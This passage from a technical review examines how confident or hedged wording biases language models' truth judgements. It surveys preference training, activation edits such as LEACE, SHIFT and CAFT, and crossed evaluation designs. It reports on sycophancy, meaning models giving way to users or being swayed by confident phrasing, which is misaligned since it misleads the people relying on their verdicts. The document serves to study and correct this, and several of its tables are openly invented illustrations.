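3. A simulated user disagrees, and five replies to the user range from holding firm to full agreement. If the model's confidence is in the top third, the three firmest replies count as good and the other two as bad. In the bottom third the order reverses, and in the middle third the two extremes are bad.
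4. Each good reply paired with each bad one gives six preference pairs. The model trains on them with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other and needs no separate reward model.

The researchers trained models on exam questions and tested them on mathematics, logic, common sense and a mixed set. In half of the tests, the model's first answer was right and the user's was wrong, and in the other half it was the reverse. The score is the average over the two halves, so a model that always or never gives way to the user gets 50%. Before training, LLaMA-3 8B scored close to that, with 50.9% on common sense and 50.3% on logic. After training, it scored 70.9% and 75.2%. Its gain on mathematics was smaller, from 57.8% to 65.2%.

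AFICE trains a model to rely on its own answer in proportion to how well it seems to know the subject, which corresponds to the prior odds in Bayes' rule. It does not specifically address the user's tone. The experiments varied whether the user was right but not how sure they sounded, so the trained models might still give way more readily to a user who says "I'm certain". To address this, a developer could write each dispute in a confident and a hedged version, with the same preferred replies for both. A more serious weakness is that entropy measures whether the model's answers agree with one another, and a model can repeat the same misconception every time. The training would then make it defend that misconception more firmly against users who are right.

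### Transfer to new cues and cost in accuracy

| Method | Transfer beyond the training cues | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing discovered patterns (Ravuru and Srivastava) | patterns must first be found, and RoBERTa and BERT rely on different ones | up to 1.2 points for the best method on MNLI |
| Recalibrating rewards (Leng and colleagues) | covers numerical ratings, not boosters or hedges | none on GSM8K |
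| Supervised fine-tuning (baseline of Wang and colleagues) | none to authority, some to distraction | Qwen3-4B gained 9.2 points without cues, Qwen3-1.7B lost 15.5 |
| Epistemic Independence Training (Wang and colleagues) | large for distraction, unclear for authority | none, accuracy without cues rose |
| Training judges with cues (Zhou and colleagues) | no cue type held out | 1.0 to 2.6 points on original pairs, 2.6 to 4.0 on JudgeBench |
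| AFICE (Zhao and colleagues) | to new subjects, with no variation in tone | main results cover only disputed answers |

Transfer to new cues is hard to predict. Training Qwen3-4B on majority opinion helped more against distraction than against authority, although an appeal to authority is more like the training cue. A developer who cares about boosters and hedges should therefore train on them directly. The safest data would pair every core claim, true or false, with both kinds of cue, so that no rule about tone can lower the loss. A model trained only on "definitely" and "might" could still learn to handle just those two words, so the cues should come from a long list, with some held out for testing.

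## Correcting the bias by editing internal activations

A developer who has a model's weights can edit its activations while it runs, without changing the weights, so that "definitely" or "might" no longer affects the verdict. This takes a few hundred matched pairs and no training run, and the developer can switch the edit off again. No published study appears to have done this for boosters and hedges and then measured truth judgements. The closest, *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, removed assertiveness directions from a small model but checked only how well the model still rated assertiveness. The procedure below is therefore inferred from work on other cues, mainly gender, sycophancy and the biases of judges.

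### From matched pairs to an edit

1. Take equal numbers of true and false core claims, and word each one with a booster and with a hedge. Put both versions into the prompt that the model will receive in use. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) estimated each of its directions from 200 pairs of prompts, which gives an idea of the quantity.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer. Average the difference between the two wordings over all *N* claims, and scale the result to length 1:

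$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{\text{boosted}} - h_i^{\text{hedged}}\big) \qquad\qquad c = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

3. Choose a layer by trying the edit at each candidate layer on a separate set of claims.
4. At the chosen layer, remove the component of every activation that lies along *c*:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot c)\,c$$

5. Ask for the verdicts again, on claims that played no part in the earlier steps.

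The product *h*·*c* measures how far the activation extends along the confidence direction. The edit sets this product to 0 for every input, so the edited activations for boosted and hedged claims do not differ along *c*.

The third step requires intervention because the layer where a probe reads a property best may not be the layer where the property matters most. The paper *LEACE* (2023) removed part-of-speech information from the activations of the language model BERT, one layer at a time. Probes read parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but removing the information hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 11. Xu and colleagues chose the layer where activations with and without a cue were easiest to separate. This is quicker, but it could select the wrong layer for the same reason.

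The invented verdict margins below show how a developer might choose.

| Layer edited | Booster's effect on the margin | Gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Layer 16 is the best choice here. An edit at layer 24 removes slightly more of the booster's effect but halves the gap, so it damages the truth judgement itself.

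The edit should also cover every token from the cue onwards. If the developer edits only the last token at layer 16, the activation at "definitely" still carries the signal, and attention at layer 17 can copy it to the last token again.

A single direction may miss part of the effect. Most judges in EMBER marked down both boosted and hedged answers relative to plain ones, but subtracting the average activations for one style from those for the other cancels any shift the two share. Suppose a booster moves activations by (1, 2) and a hedge moves them by (−1, 2). The difference is (2, 0), so removing that direction leaves the second coordinate unchanged, even if that coordinate lowers the verdict. With a plain version of every claim, the developer can estimate separate directions for boosters and hedges and remove the plane they span.

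### Removing a component or subtracting a fixed amount

Steering with a negative strength, *h*′ = *h* − α*c*, subtracts the same amount from every activation, although it looks much like removal. If boosted, plain and hedged versions of a claim lie at 5, 3 and 1 along the confidence direction, steering shifts all three equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

| Wording | Before | Subtract 2 | Remove | Replace with the plain average |
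|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Plain | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Hedged | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Subtracting the same amount from all three versions leaves them as far apart as before. To correct the bias, the developer would have to subtract 2 from boosted claims only and add 2 to hedged ones, which requires a reliable detector for both kinds of cue. This correction also assumes that "definitely" and "it is an indisputable fact that" shift activations by the same amount. Removal needs no detector because the amount it takes away depends on the activation.

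Removal has its own fault in this example, since no ordinary claim lies at 0 and later layers may respond oddly to an activation they never received in training. The last column avoids this by moving every activation to the average position of plain claims, *a*:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot c - a)\,c$$

Either way, the edit removes all variation along *c*, including variation unrelated to the speaker's confidence. Subtraction keeps that unrelated variation, which is a reason to prefer it when a detector is available.

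### When the confidence and truth directions overlap

A two-dimensional example shows what removal can cost. Let the truth direction be *t* = (1, 0) and the confidence direction be *c* = (0.6, 0.8). The two overlap, with *t*·*c* = 0.6. Removing *c* from the truth direction gives

$$t' = (1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.64,\ -0.48)$$

The edit leaves only 0.64 of the truth signal along its original axis. The next table shows the edit applied to four claims. A true claim starts at *t*, a false one starts at −*t*, and a booster adds 2*c*. Suppose later layers use the first coordinate as the evidence for truth.

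| Claim | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| True, plain | (1, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| True, boosted | (2.2, 1.6) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| False, plain | (−1, 0) | (−0.64, 0.48) |
| False, boosted | (0.2, 1.6) | (−0.64, 0.48) |

Before the edit, the boosted false claim has a first coordinate of 0.2, and the model accepts it. Afterwards, both wordings of the claim give −0.64, and the model rejects it. The edit removes the effect of the wording, but it also weakens all the evidence by 36%, which matters when other factors affect the verdict. For example, if a general tendency to agree adds 0.8, the model rejects the plain false claim before the edit (−1 + 0.8 = −0.2) but accepts it afterwards (−0.64 + 0.8 = 0.16).

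Part of the lost signal is now on the second axis. A newly trained probe could combine the two coordinates and recover a signal of length 0.8, but the later layers' weights were set for the original axis. In general, the share of the signal left on that axis is 1 − (*t*·*c*)², so an overlap of 0.1 leaves 0.99 and an overlap of 0.9 leaves 0.19.

Some of the overlap between the confidence and truth directions may come from the data instead of the model. For example, the model's real confidence direction might be (0, 1), at a right angle to truth, with boosted claims at 1 on that axis and hedged ones at −1. Suppose a researcher collects boosted and hedged claims from ordinary writing, where 87.5% of the boosted claims and 12.5% of the hedged ones are true. With true claims at 1 on the truth axis and false ones at −1, the boosted claims average 0.75 on that axis and the hedged ones −0.75. The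 difference between the two groups' averages is then (1.5, 2), which is (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1.

Removing this mistaken direction would needlessly weaken the truth signal and create a new bias. The real booster signal (0, 1) would become (−0.48, 0.36), so boosters, which previously had no effect on the truth axis, would now make claims look false. With matched pairs, the difference is (0, 2), and removing that direction leaves the truth signal intact.

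### What LEACE guarantees

Balanced data can't remove an overlap that exists in the model itself, but a better way of measuring the confidence in each activation can reduce the harm it causes. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the erased property from the edited activations better than it could by ignoring them. Its developers proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. Many edits meet that condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance.

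For two classes, such as boosted and hedged, the edit comes down to

$$h' = h - \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d$$

where *d* is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activations vary together. Like plain removal, LEACE subtracts a multiple of *d*, but it calculates the amount differently. Plain removal takes the whole component along *c*, so in the example it treats 0.6 of a true claim's truth signal as confidence. LEACE uses the covariance matrix to discount variation that has other causes.

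If truth and confidence are the only things that vary in the example, and they vary independently, LEACE preserves the entire truth signal. Real activations also vary for many other reasons. If the example includes random variation in every direction, and both this variation and the confidence signal are as large as the variation due to truth, LEACE preserves 0.78 of the truth signal.

Joint estimation also uses truth labels. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces a method that gives the same guarantee as LEACE while keeping the covariance between the activations and a second label. For truth judgements, that label would be whether the claim is true.

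| Edit | What the developer must estimate | Truth signal left on its axis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | confidence direction | 0.64 |
| LEACE, with other variation | confidence direction, covariance | 0.78 |
| Joint estimation | confidence direction, covariance, truth direction | 1.00 |

Keeping the full signal increases interference from an unrelated feature at (0, 1). This feature had no effect on the truth axis before the edit, but shifts it by −0.48 after plain removal and by −0.75 after joint estimation. In tests on professional biographies and toxic text, joint estimation tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods when the erased property and the task label were strongly correlated. The paper leaves open whether keeping the covariance guarantees anything about task errors.

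### What LEACE does not guarantee

A transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so they may detect differences that LEACE does not remove. Suppose boosted claims lie equally often at −2 and 2 along some direction, and hedged ones lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a layer that responds to distance from 0 can separate them perfectly. The researchers suspect that no practical edit can make a property undetectable to every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

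The guarantee also covers only the edited layer. To erase a property throughout a model, the researchers fitted and applied LEACE one layer at a time, fitting it at each layer to activations that already reflected the earlier edits. Fitting LEACE to all layers at once on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the next layer's input.

They tested this on part-of-speech information in seven models. Erasing it from LLaMA-7B raised the average loss in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so a researcher who had used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. The researchers called for tests on much narrower properties, and a speaker's confidence would be one.

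The third limit concerns groups within the data. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier recognised it for men and for women, and they used the typical difference as their measure of bias.

| Representations | Accuracy on professions | Gap between men and women |
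|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier fitted again | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Most of the gap returned once they fitted the classifier to the edited representations. This is consistent with the guarantee, which makes the averages for men and women equal overall but allows them to differ among nurses or among surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws this distinction and studies erasure within each class of the task.

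For truth judgements, the classes are true and false claims. A booster that moved true claims down by 1 on the truth axis and false claims up by 1 would leave the overall average unchanged. LEACE would therefore erase nothing, even though the booster had brought true and false claims closer together.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

All of these edits start from labelled examples of the cue. With a sparse autoencoder, a developer can instead look for unwanted signals without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

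$$h = \sum_i f_i\,v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each direction *vᵢ* is a feature, *fᵢ* is how strongly it is present, *b* is a constant and ε is the part the sum does not capture. Training penalises the total strength, so most *fᵢ* are 0 for any given text. A person can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages where it is strongest. This is rarely possible for a single neuron.

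Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to correct a classifier. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's predictions, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
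4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data with those features still at zero.

They tested it on Pythia-70M, a small language model, in a deliberately difficult case where the training biographies were all of male professors or female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Of the 67 features that mattered to the classifier, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as one that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the percentage of cases in which the prediction matched the person's gender, so 50 means the predictions didn't depend on gender.

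| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with further training came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The human choices did at least as well as an automatic selection based on gender labels.

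Gender was the only cue they tested. Later papers have used the same biographies. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of SHIFT to compare autoencoders, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses SHIFT as a baseline. A fact-checker trained on claims whose boosters predict the label would be a natural next test.

The second step would be harder there because a feature that responds to "may" is sometimes needed to judge the core claim, as in the penicillin example, whereas gender is never relevant to whether someone is a nurse. The features in these autoencoders also failed to capture 1 to 15% of the variance, which could contain some of the signal.

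### Fine-tuning while a direction is removed

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions from a model's activations during training. At each training step, the developer projects out these directions both when the model computes its output and when the training algorithm calculates the weight updates. The model can't lower its loss by using those directions, so training should teach it to rely on something else. At deployment, the model runs without any edit to its activations.

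To train a fact-checker, the developer would remove *c* while fine-tuning on claims whose wording happens to predict their labels. This would only prevent the fine-tuning from making the model depend on wording. If the model already favoured confident wording, the bias could return when the developer restored *c*, because the training would not have corrected it. Activation consistency training, by contrast, penalises the differences that wording already makes.

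In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested CAFT as a baseline in nine experiments. The training data in each combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and a good method would teach only the wanted one. In one experiment, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports translated into French, and the researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. Other unwanted traits included sycophancy, hate speech and the ability to write in a cipher.

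On average over the nine experiments, CAFT gave a worse compromise between the two traits than several alternatives. One of these, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction during training and removes it at deployment. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training should shift the weights less towards it. The researchers' own method, which did best on average, instead adds a small set of weights already trained to show the unwanted trait, then discards them at the end. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

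The results on sycophancy are the most relevant. One experiment used a model without instruction tuning and data that combined sycophancy with writing in capitals. Only the researchers' own method reduced the sycophancy, and it did so only partly. None of the experiments varied how confident a user sounded. One of the desired traits was stating a level of confidence, but this applied to the model's own answers.

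### An edit that seemed to improve calibration

A change in a model's behaviour can look like a correction but actually be a new fault. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino tried to use sparse-autoencoder features to improve Qwen3.6-27B's refusals, so that it would answer questions about known people and things and refuse questions about unknown ones. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814, somewhat below two simple probes (0.887 and 0.859). Steering with that feature had no effect on refusals.

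Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the total, which made the model invent answers. When Claude checked whether the answers were correct, the share of wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of right answers had fallen from 8% to 0%. The edit had looked successful based on refusals alone, which changed far more than when 200 random features were removed, by 4 to 8 standard deviations.

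If the remaining responses were refusals, the refusal rate fell from 30% to 23%, which would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only refusals of questions about known entities. The random comparison could not reveal the problem either, because it shows that the effect is specific to the chosen features but not that it is the intended effect. A flip rate has the same weakness, since an edit could lower it by making every verdict worse.

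How well a feature predicts errors is also a poor guide to whether it is worth editing. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examined features selected because they predicted a model's errors on multiple-choice questions. The researchers steered along a selected feature at three increasing strengths in each of 8,256 cases. The effect grew steadily with strength in 51.8% of these cases, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen features.

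Removing the direction estimated from boosters and hedges could also change how often a judge declines to give a verdict, if that direction overlaps with the one for the model's confidence in its own answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence in its answers cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. A developer can estimate both directions and check the angle between them before making the edit.

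### Matching the edit to the mechanism

Steering along a direction can change a model's verdicts even if confident wording does not normally act through that direction. Suppose the verdict margin is *m* = *x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the truth signal, and a booster adds 2 to *x*₂. The booster then raises the margin by 0.5. Steering the activation by 0.5 along the first axis has the same effect on the margin, although the booster does not change *x*₁. A researcher who saw only this steering result might remove the first axis, which would destroy the truth signal and leave the booster's effect intact. Removing the second axis instead would correct the bias without losing the truth signal.

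Confident wording affects a model's truth judgements through a direction in its activations only if the wording changes activations along that direction and later layers respond to the change. Adding the direction tests only whether later layers respond. Removing it from confidently worded prompts tests both conditions, provided that the rest of the model still works. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a successful intervention supports claims only about the conditions tested, so the edit may still fail on new kinds of input.

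In experiments on sycophancy, the effect of steering depended on the direction chosen. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared two directions in Gemma 3. Steering along a truthfulness direction made the model's answers more accurate but hardly reduced how often users talked it out of correct ones. Steering along a sycophancy direction made this happen much less often, with little effect on accuracy. By analogy, making a judge more truthful in general might do little to reduce the influence of confident words such as "definitely".

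| Edit | Mechanism it presupposes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a fixed amount from boosted claims | boosters shift every claim equally, and the developer can detect them | the amount is wrong for unfamiliar wording |
| Removing *c* near the output | the model adds the confidence signal late, apart from its truth signal | the truth signal has already changed in earlier layers |
| Removing *c* in earlier layers | the confidence signal alters the truth signal after that point | later layers can't interpret hedges |
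| LEACE or joint estimation | the signal is linear, with a similar effect on true and false claims | a non-linear signal survives |
| SHIFT | a classifier relies on features that a person can recognise | one feature has both relevant and irrelevant uses |
| CAFT | fine-tuning would create the dependence | an existing dependence remains |

None of these edits suits a model in which confident wording changes how much the model relies on its memory, because the error then differs from claim to claim. A booster brings true and false claims closer together along the truth direction, so removing that direction would not help either.

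## Testing whether a correction worked

Several of the corrections described so far did well in tests where the confident answer was always wrong, but a judge that only distrusted the word "definitely" would also do well in those tests. To distinguish a working correction from such a judge, a test must use confident, plain and hedged wording for both true and false claims.

### The crossed test

A test can use 100 true and 100 false core claims, each written in three wordings, for a total of 600 prompts. The question in every prompt is about the core claim, so the right verdict is the same in all three wordings. The invented results below show how many claims out of 100 each judge labelled true.

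| Judge | True, boosted | True, plain | True, hedged | False, boosted | False, plain | False, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 95 | 85 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Corrected | 86 | 85 | 83 | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Overcorrected | 65 | 85 | 95 | 5 | 15 | 35 |

The biased judge is right about 245 true claims (95 + 85 + 65) and 245 false ones (65 + 85 + 95), so its accuracy is 490/600, or 81.7%. Its flip rate has to be counted from individual pairs, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals. Suppose adding a booster changes 34 of the judge's 200 plain verdicts from "false" to "true" and 4 from "true" to "false". The flip rate is then 38/200, or 19%, and the signed shift is 30/200, or +15 points. The other flip rates below use similar assumed counts, and happen to be the same for boosters and hedges.

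| Judge | Accuracy, all 600 | Accuracy, boosted false and hedged true claims only | Flip rate | Signed shift, booster | Signed shift, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 81.7% | 65% | 19% | +15 | −15 |
| Corrected | 84.7% | 83% | 5.5% | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Overcorrected | 81.7% | 95% | 19% | −15 | +15 |

Overall accuracy is the same for the biased and overcorrected judges, and only three points higher for the corrected one. On the one-sided test in the third column, the overcorrected judge scores highest, by 12 points. The flip rate distinguishes the corrected judge from the other two, but only the signed shift distinguishes those two from each other. Boosters and hedges need separate signed shifts, because the two shifts average to zero for all three judges. Accuracy still needs to be measured, because a judge that answers "false" to everything has a flip rate and a signed shift of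 zero.

This problem also occurs in real tests. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers and found that judges that return probabilities instead of text tended to score the cited answer lower. The median judge's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citations, but fell to 41% when the better answer had them. The benchmark they built on puts its citations on the worse answer, so a test using only that benchmark would have counted this bias as a 15-point improvement.

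*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) is the closest published experiment to the crossed test. It put multiple-choice questions in six African languages to seven open-weight models. In 2,626 cases where a model's first answer was wrong, the experimenters suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. They either endorsed the suggestion or told the model that an earlier answer had proposed it and asked the model to verify it. The effect of endorsement differed by 1.1 points between true and false suggestions (95% confidence interval −3.5 to 1.4). Endorsement apparently swayed these models about equally whether the suggestion was true or false, although the experiment does not prove that the effects are equal.

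A second experiment by Awuni and colleagues shows how a correction can reduce errors but increase a model's dependence on wording. The researchers took questions that a model had first answered correctly, then named a wrong option as either a "candidate answer" or the "correct answer". Some prompts also told the model to verify the question independently.

| Prompt | Chose the wrong option when it was a candidate | Chose it when the prompt asserted it |
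|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 54.1% | 74.7% |
| Told to verify | 26.8% | 67.0% |

The instruction made models accept fewer falsehoods in both wordings, so anyone who counted only errors would call it a success. But the gap between the wordings grew from about 21 points to 40. (The cue here is assertion as opposed to suggestion, which is a larger difference than adding "definitely" to a plain statement.)

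### Checks for overcorrection and transfer

A correction can pass the crossed test but fail on material the test did not include. Each check below needs its own set of examples.

| Check | Example | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen wording | "London is the capital of France, no two ways about it." | same verdict as for the plain claim |
| Another language | "La capitale de la France est certainement Londres." | same verdict as for the plain claim |
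| Longer passage | a page about a drug trial with every sentence hedged | same verdict on the trial's result |
| Unknown claim | "My neighbour's cat is definitely called Oskar." | "can't tell" in every wording |
| Hedge that belongs to the claim | "Penicillin may cause a fatal allergic reaction", with and without "may" | different verdicts |
| Speaker with a known record | a speaker who rarely says "definitely" when wrong | a shift that matches the record |

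Testing a correction on only one or two phrases shows little about whether it works, because the effect of wording varies so much between phrases. In the second experiment by Awuni and colleagues, asserting the wrong option raised its selection rate by 42.5 points with one set of phrasings, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. In a separate test in Twi, Qwen3-8B accepted the suggestion in 70.8% of cases with the original wording and 4.2% with a paraphrase.

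The held-out phrases should include extreme ones. Nguyen and Salim varied the percentage in "I am X% confident that" and asked models whether the user held the belief. From 0% to 80%, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18% to 48%, depending on the model. A test that stopped at 80% would have missed this drop. The question was about belief, though, so the size of the drop may not carry over to truth judgements.

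A correction may also not work on new subjects. *SWAY* uses a prompt that makes a model consider the opposite nudge, with examples from debate questions. For most models, the prompt also reduced sycophancy on moral dilemmas and on choices between two answers. On the choices between answers, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected again, and Gemma 3 4B became more sycophantic when the nudge expressed medium certainty.

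A booster translated into another language may sound more or less certain than the original. Awuni and colleagues had two native speakers per language review 36 translated prompts. The reviewers agreed on whether to accept or revise 29 of them, and some of the disagreements were about how certain a phrase sounded. A smaller effect in Yoruba than in English could therefore come from the translation.

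Longer passages usually contain both boosters and hedges, and their effects don't simply add up. *Style over Substance?* varied them separately in scientific papers that three models reviewed. Adding hedges to confidently worded papers lowered all three models' scores, as did adding boosters to cautiously worded papers. Removing boosters from confident papers made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the version with boosters higher. These scores measure quality rather than truth, but they suggest that a test on longer passages needs mixed wordings as well as purely boosted and purely hedged ones.

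Testing claims whose truth the model doesn't know is important because uncertain verdicts flip most easily. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, cues flipped 30% of verdicts that the judge had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Du and colleagues tested only facts that a model got right, so their results leave out many uncertain cases. One correct answer is also weak evidence that a model knows a fact. When Awuni and colleagues reordered the options and asked again, the models gave a readable, correct answer in only 611 of the 1,415 cases they had initially got right. Yet the effect of assertion in those 611 cases was 34.8 points, slightly larger than in the full set, so knowing the answer did not protect these models much.

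A developer can check whether a correction has damaged a model's understanding of hedges by asking it a second question about the same sentences. Nguyen and Salim did this for a different fault. They reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to a claim so that it would confirm that the user held a belief instead of checking whether the belief was true. On false claims, its accuracy on the belief question rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy on whether the claim was true fell only from 83% to 80%. For confidence cues, the developer would ask whether London is the capital of France, and then how sure the speaker sounds. The answers to the second question should still depend on the wording.

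When the prompt gives the speaker's record, Bayes' rule determines how far confident wording should shift the model's judgement. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses similar scenarios about tests with a stated accuracy. In one set, the test has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-positive rate, so a positive result should raise starting probabilities of 1%, 10% and 30% to 8.33%, 50% and 79.41%. A developer could replace the test with a speaker who says "definitely" in 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. On hearing "definitely", a judge meant to weight confidence by reliability should move from 10% to 50%, while one trained for strict invariance would stay at 10%. The claims should be ones the model can't check, because a model that knows the answer may reasonably ignore the source, as the same paper points out about its numerical hints.

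Researchers have applied few of these checks to a correction. *SWAY* tests new subjects and, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the response to real evidence. Wang and colleagues tried their training method on new types of cue, and Nguyen and Salim used a control question. The work on African languages and on scientific papers mainly measured the effect of wording. No published study appears to have applied the last two checks in the table to a correction for boosters and hedges.

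### Checking the mechanism after the correction

Two corrected models can give the same verdicts for different reasons, and the reason affects how they handle new wording. To help distinguish these cases, the developer can measure whether activations for boosted and plain statements still differ along the confidence direction, and whether adding that direction to the activations still changes the verdict, as it did in the original model. Training can rotate the direction, so the developer should estimate it again in the corrected model and try both the original and new estimates.

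| Activations still differ | Adding the direction changes the verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the model registers the wording, but its verdict no longer depends on it |
| no | yes | the model doesn't register the tested phrases, but others could still sway it |
| yes | yes | something else in the model cancels the effect |
| no | no | the signal has gone, perhaps along with the ability to interpret hedges |

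The first row is the best outcome, and the third is the most misleading. Suppose a booster still adds 1 to the verdict margin by its old route, but training has created a new route that subtracts 1 whenever the prompt contains "definitely". The two effects cancel, so adding "definitely" doesn't change the verdict. If the prompt contains "no two ways about it" instead, only the old route is active, and the whole bias returns. Activation patching in the corrected model can expose this. When the developer copies activations from the boosted run into the plain run along one route at a time, the margin changes by +1 for the old route and −1 for the new one. If the bias had really been removed, both changes would be near zero.

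The cue can also return in later layers after an edit to activations. If the edit is at layer 16, the developer should train new probes on the layers after it, including a non-linear probe, and check whether they can distinguish boosted claims from hedged ones. If they can, activation patching shows whether the recovered signal affects the model's verdict.

An edit also needs a comparison with edits along random directions, rescaled to the same size. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. If the confidence component is a quarter of the length, removing it changes the activation 16 times as much as removing a random component. Without rescaling, the random edit will look harmless simply because it is small. If none of 99 rescaled random edits reduces the flip rate as much as the real edit, the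 p-value is 1/100.

As Joshi and colleagues argue in *Position*, even a good result supports claims only about the conditions tested, so the developer should repeat these checks with new kinds of booster.

### Models that were robust for the wrong reasons

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, studied both the behaviour and the activations of three small models. The questions were about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and the user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the models used language that asserts the scientific consensus, then trained probes to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones. The first two columns of results are for climate questions asked once. The last column gives the change in an assertiveness score over five turns of growing pressure.

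| Model | Change in assertive language, neutral to strongly sceptical | Best probe accuracy | Change over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.119 | 100% | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.054 | 100% | −0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.002 | 72% | +0.17 |

Judged by its answers to single questions, Mistral was the most robust, because the user's scepticism barely changed them. Cheon argues that this was only because Mistral hardly detected the scepticism, and the change under longer pressure supports this. Llama detected the scepticism and asserted the consensus almost three times as often, which would appear in the crossed test as a signed shift in the opposite direction from sycophancy. This reaction was not stable either, since with sceptical users Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths less firmly.

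The evidence about activations is weaker than the title suggests. An accuracy of 72% (confidence interval 58% to 83%) is well above chance, so Mistral did represent some of the signal. Cheon takes a non-linear probe's score of only 46% as a sign that there was no hidden structure to find, but such a probe can also fail because it has too few examples. Patching was inconclusive, because copying neutral activations into Llama's sceptical runs restored the neutral behaviour in half of the items (p = 0.39) and Cheon did not establish a clear positive control. The study also measured assertive language in open answers and did not test truth judgements.

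A corrected judge with a flip rate near zero could be disregarding confident wording or failing to detect it. A judge that fails to detect it may be acceptable as a fact-checker that sees only short claims. It is riskier in conversation, where the pressure can build up, and it would probably fail the check on hedges that are part of the claim.

### Faulty rewrites and faulty labels

All these tests assume that the wordings differ only in confidence. Yin and colleagues checked 50 rewritten examples of each new bias by hand and confirmed that the rewrites read naturally and kept the facts. But even if all 50 are sound, up to 6% of all the rewrites could be faulty (the upper end of a 95% interval). That is enough to produce or hide a five-point change in the flip rate, so a test for effects that small needs several hundred checked pairs, or pairs built from templates.

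The results can also reveal faulty rewrites. When Lukassen and colleagues gave answers an emotional tone, differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether language-model judges changed their verdicts. Some rewrites flipped nearly every judge and others almost none, which may mean that some changed more than the tone. Reading the pairs of original and rewritten answers that flip every judge is therefore an easy way to find errors. Adding a neutral note helps test whether a note's content matters. In the same study, notes about an assistant's social identity flipped no more verdicts than a note that it was a "software engineer", so the effect came from adding a note at all.

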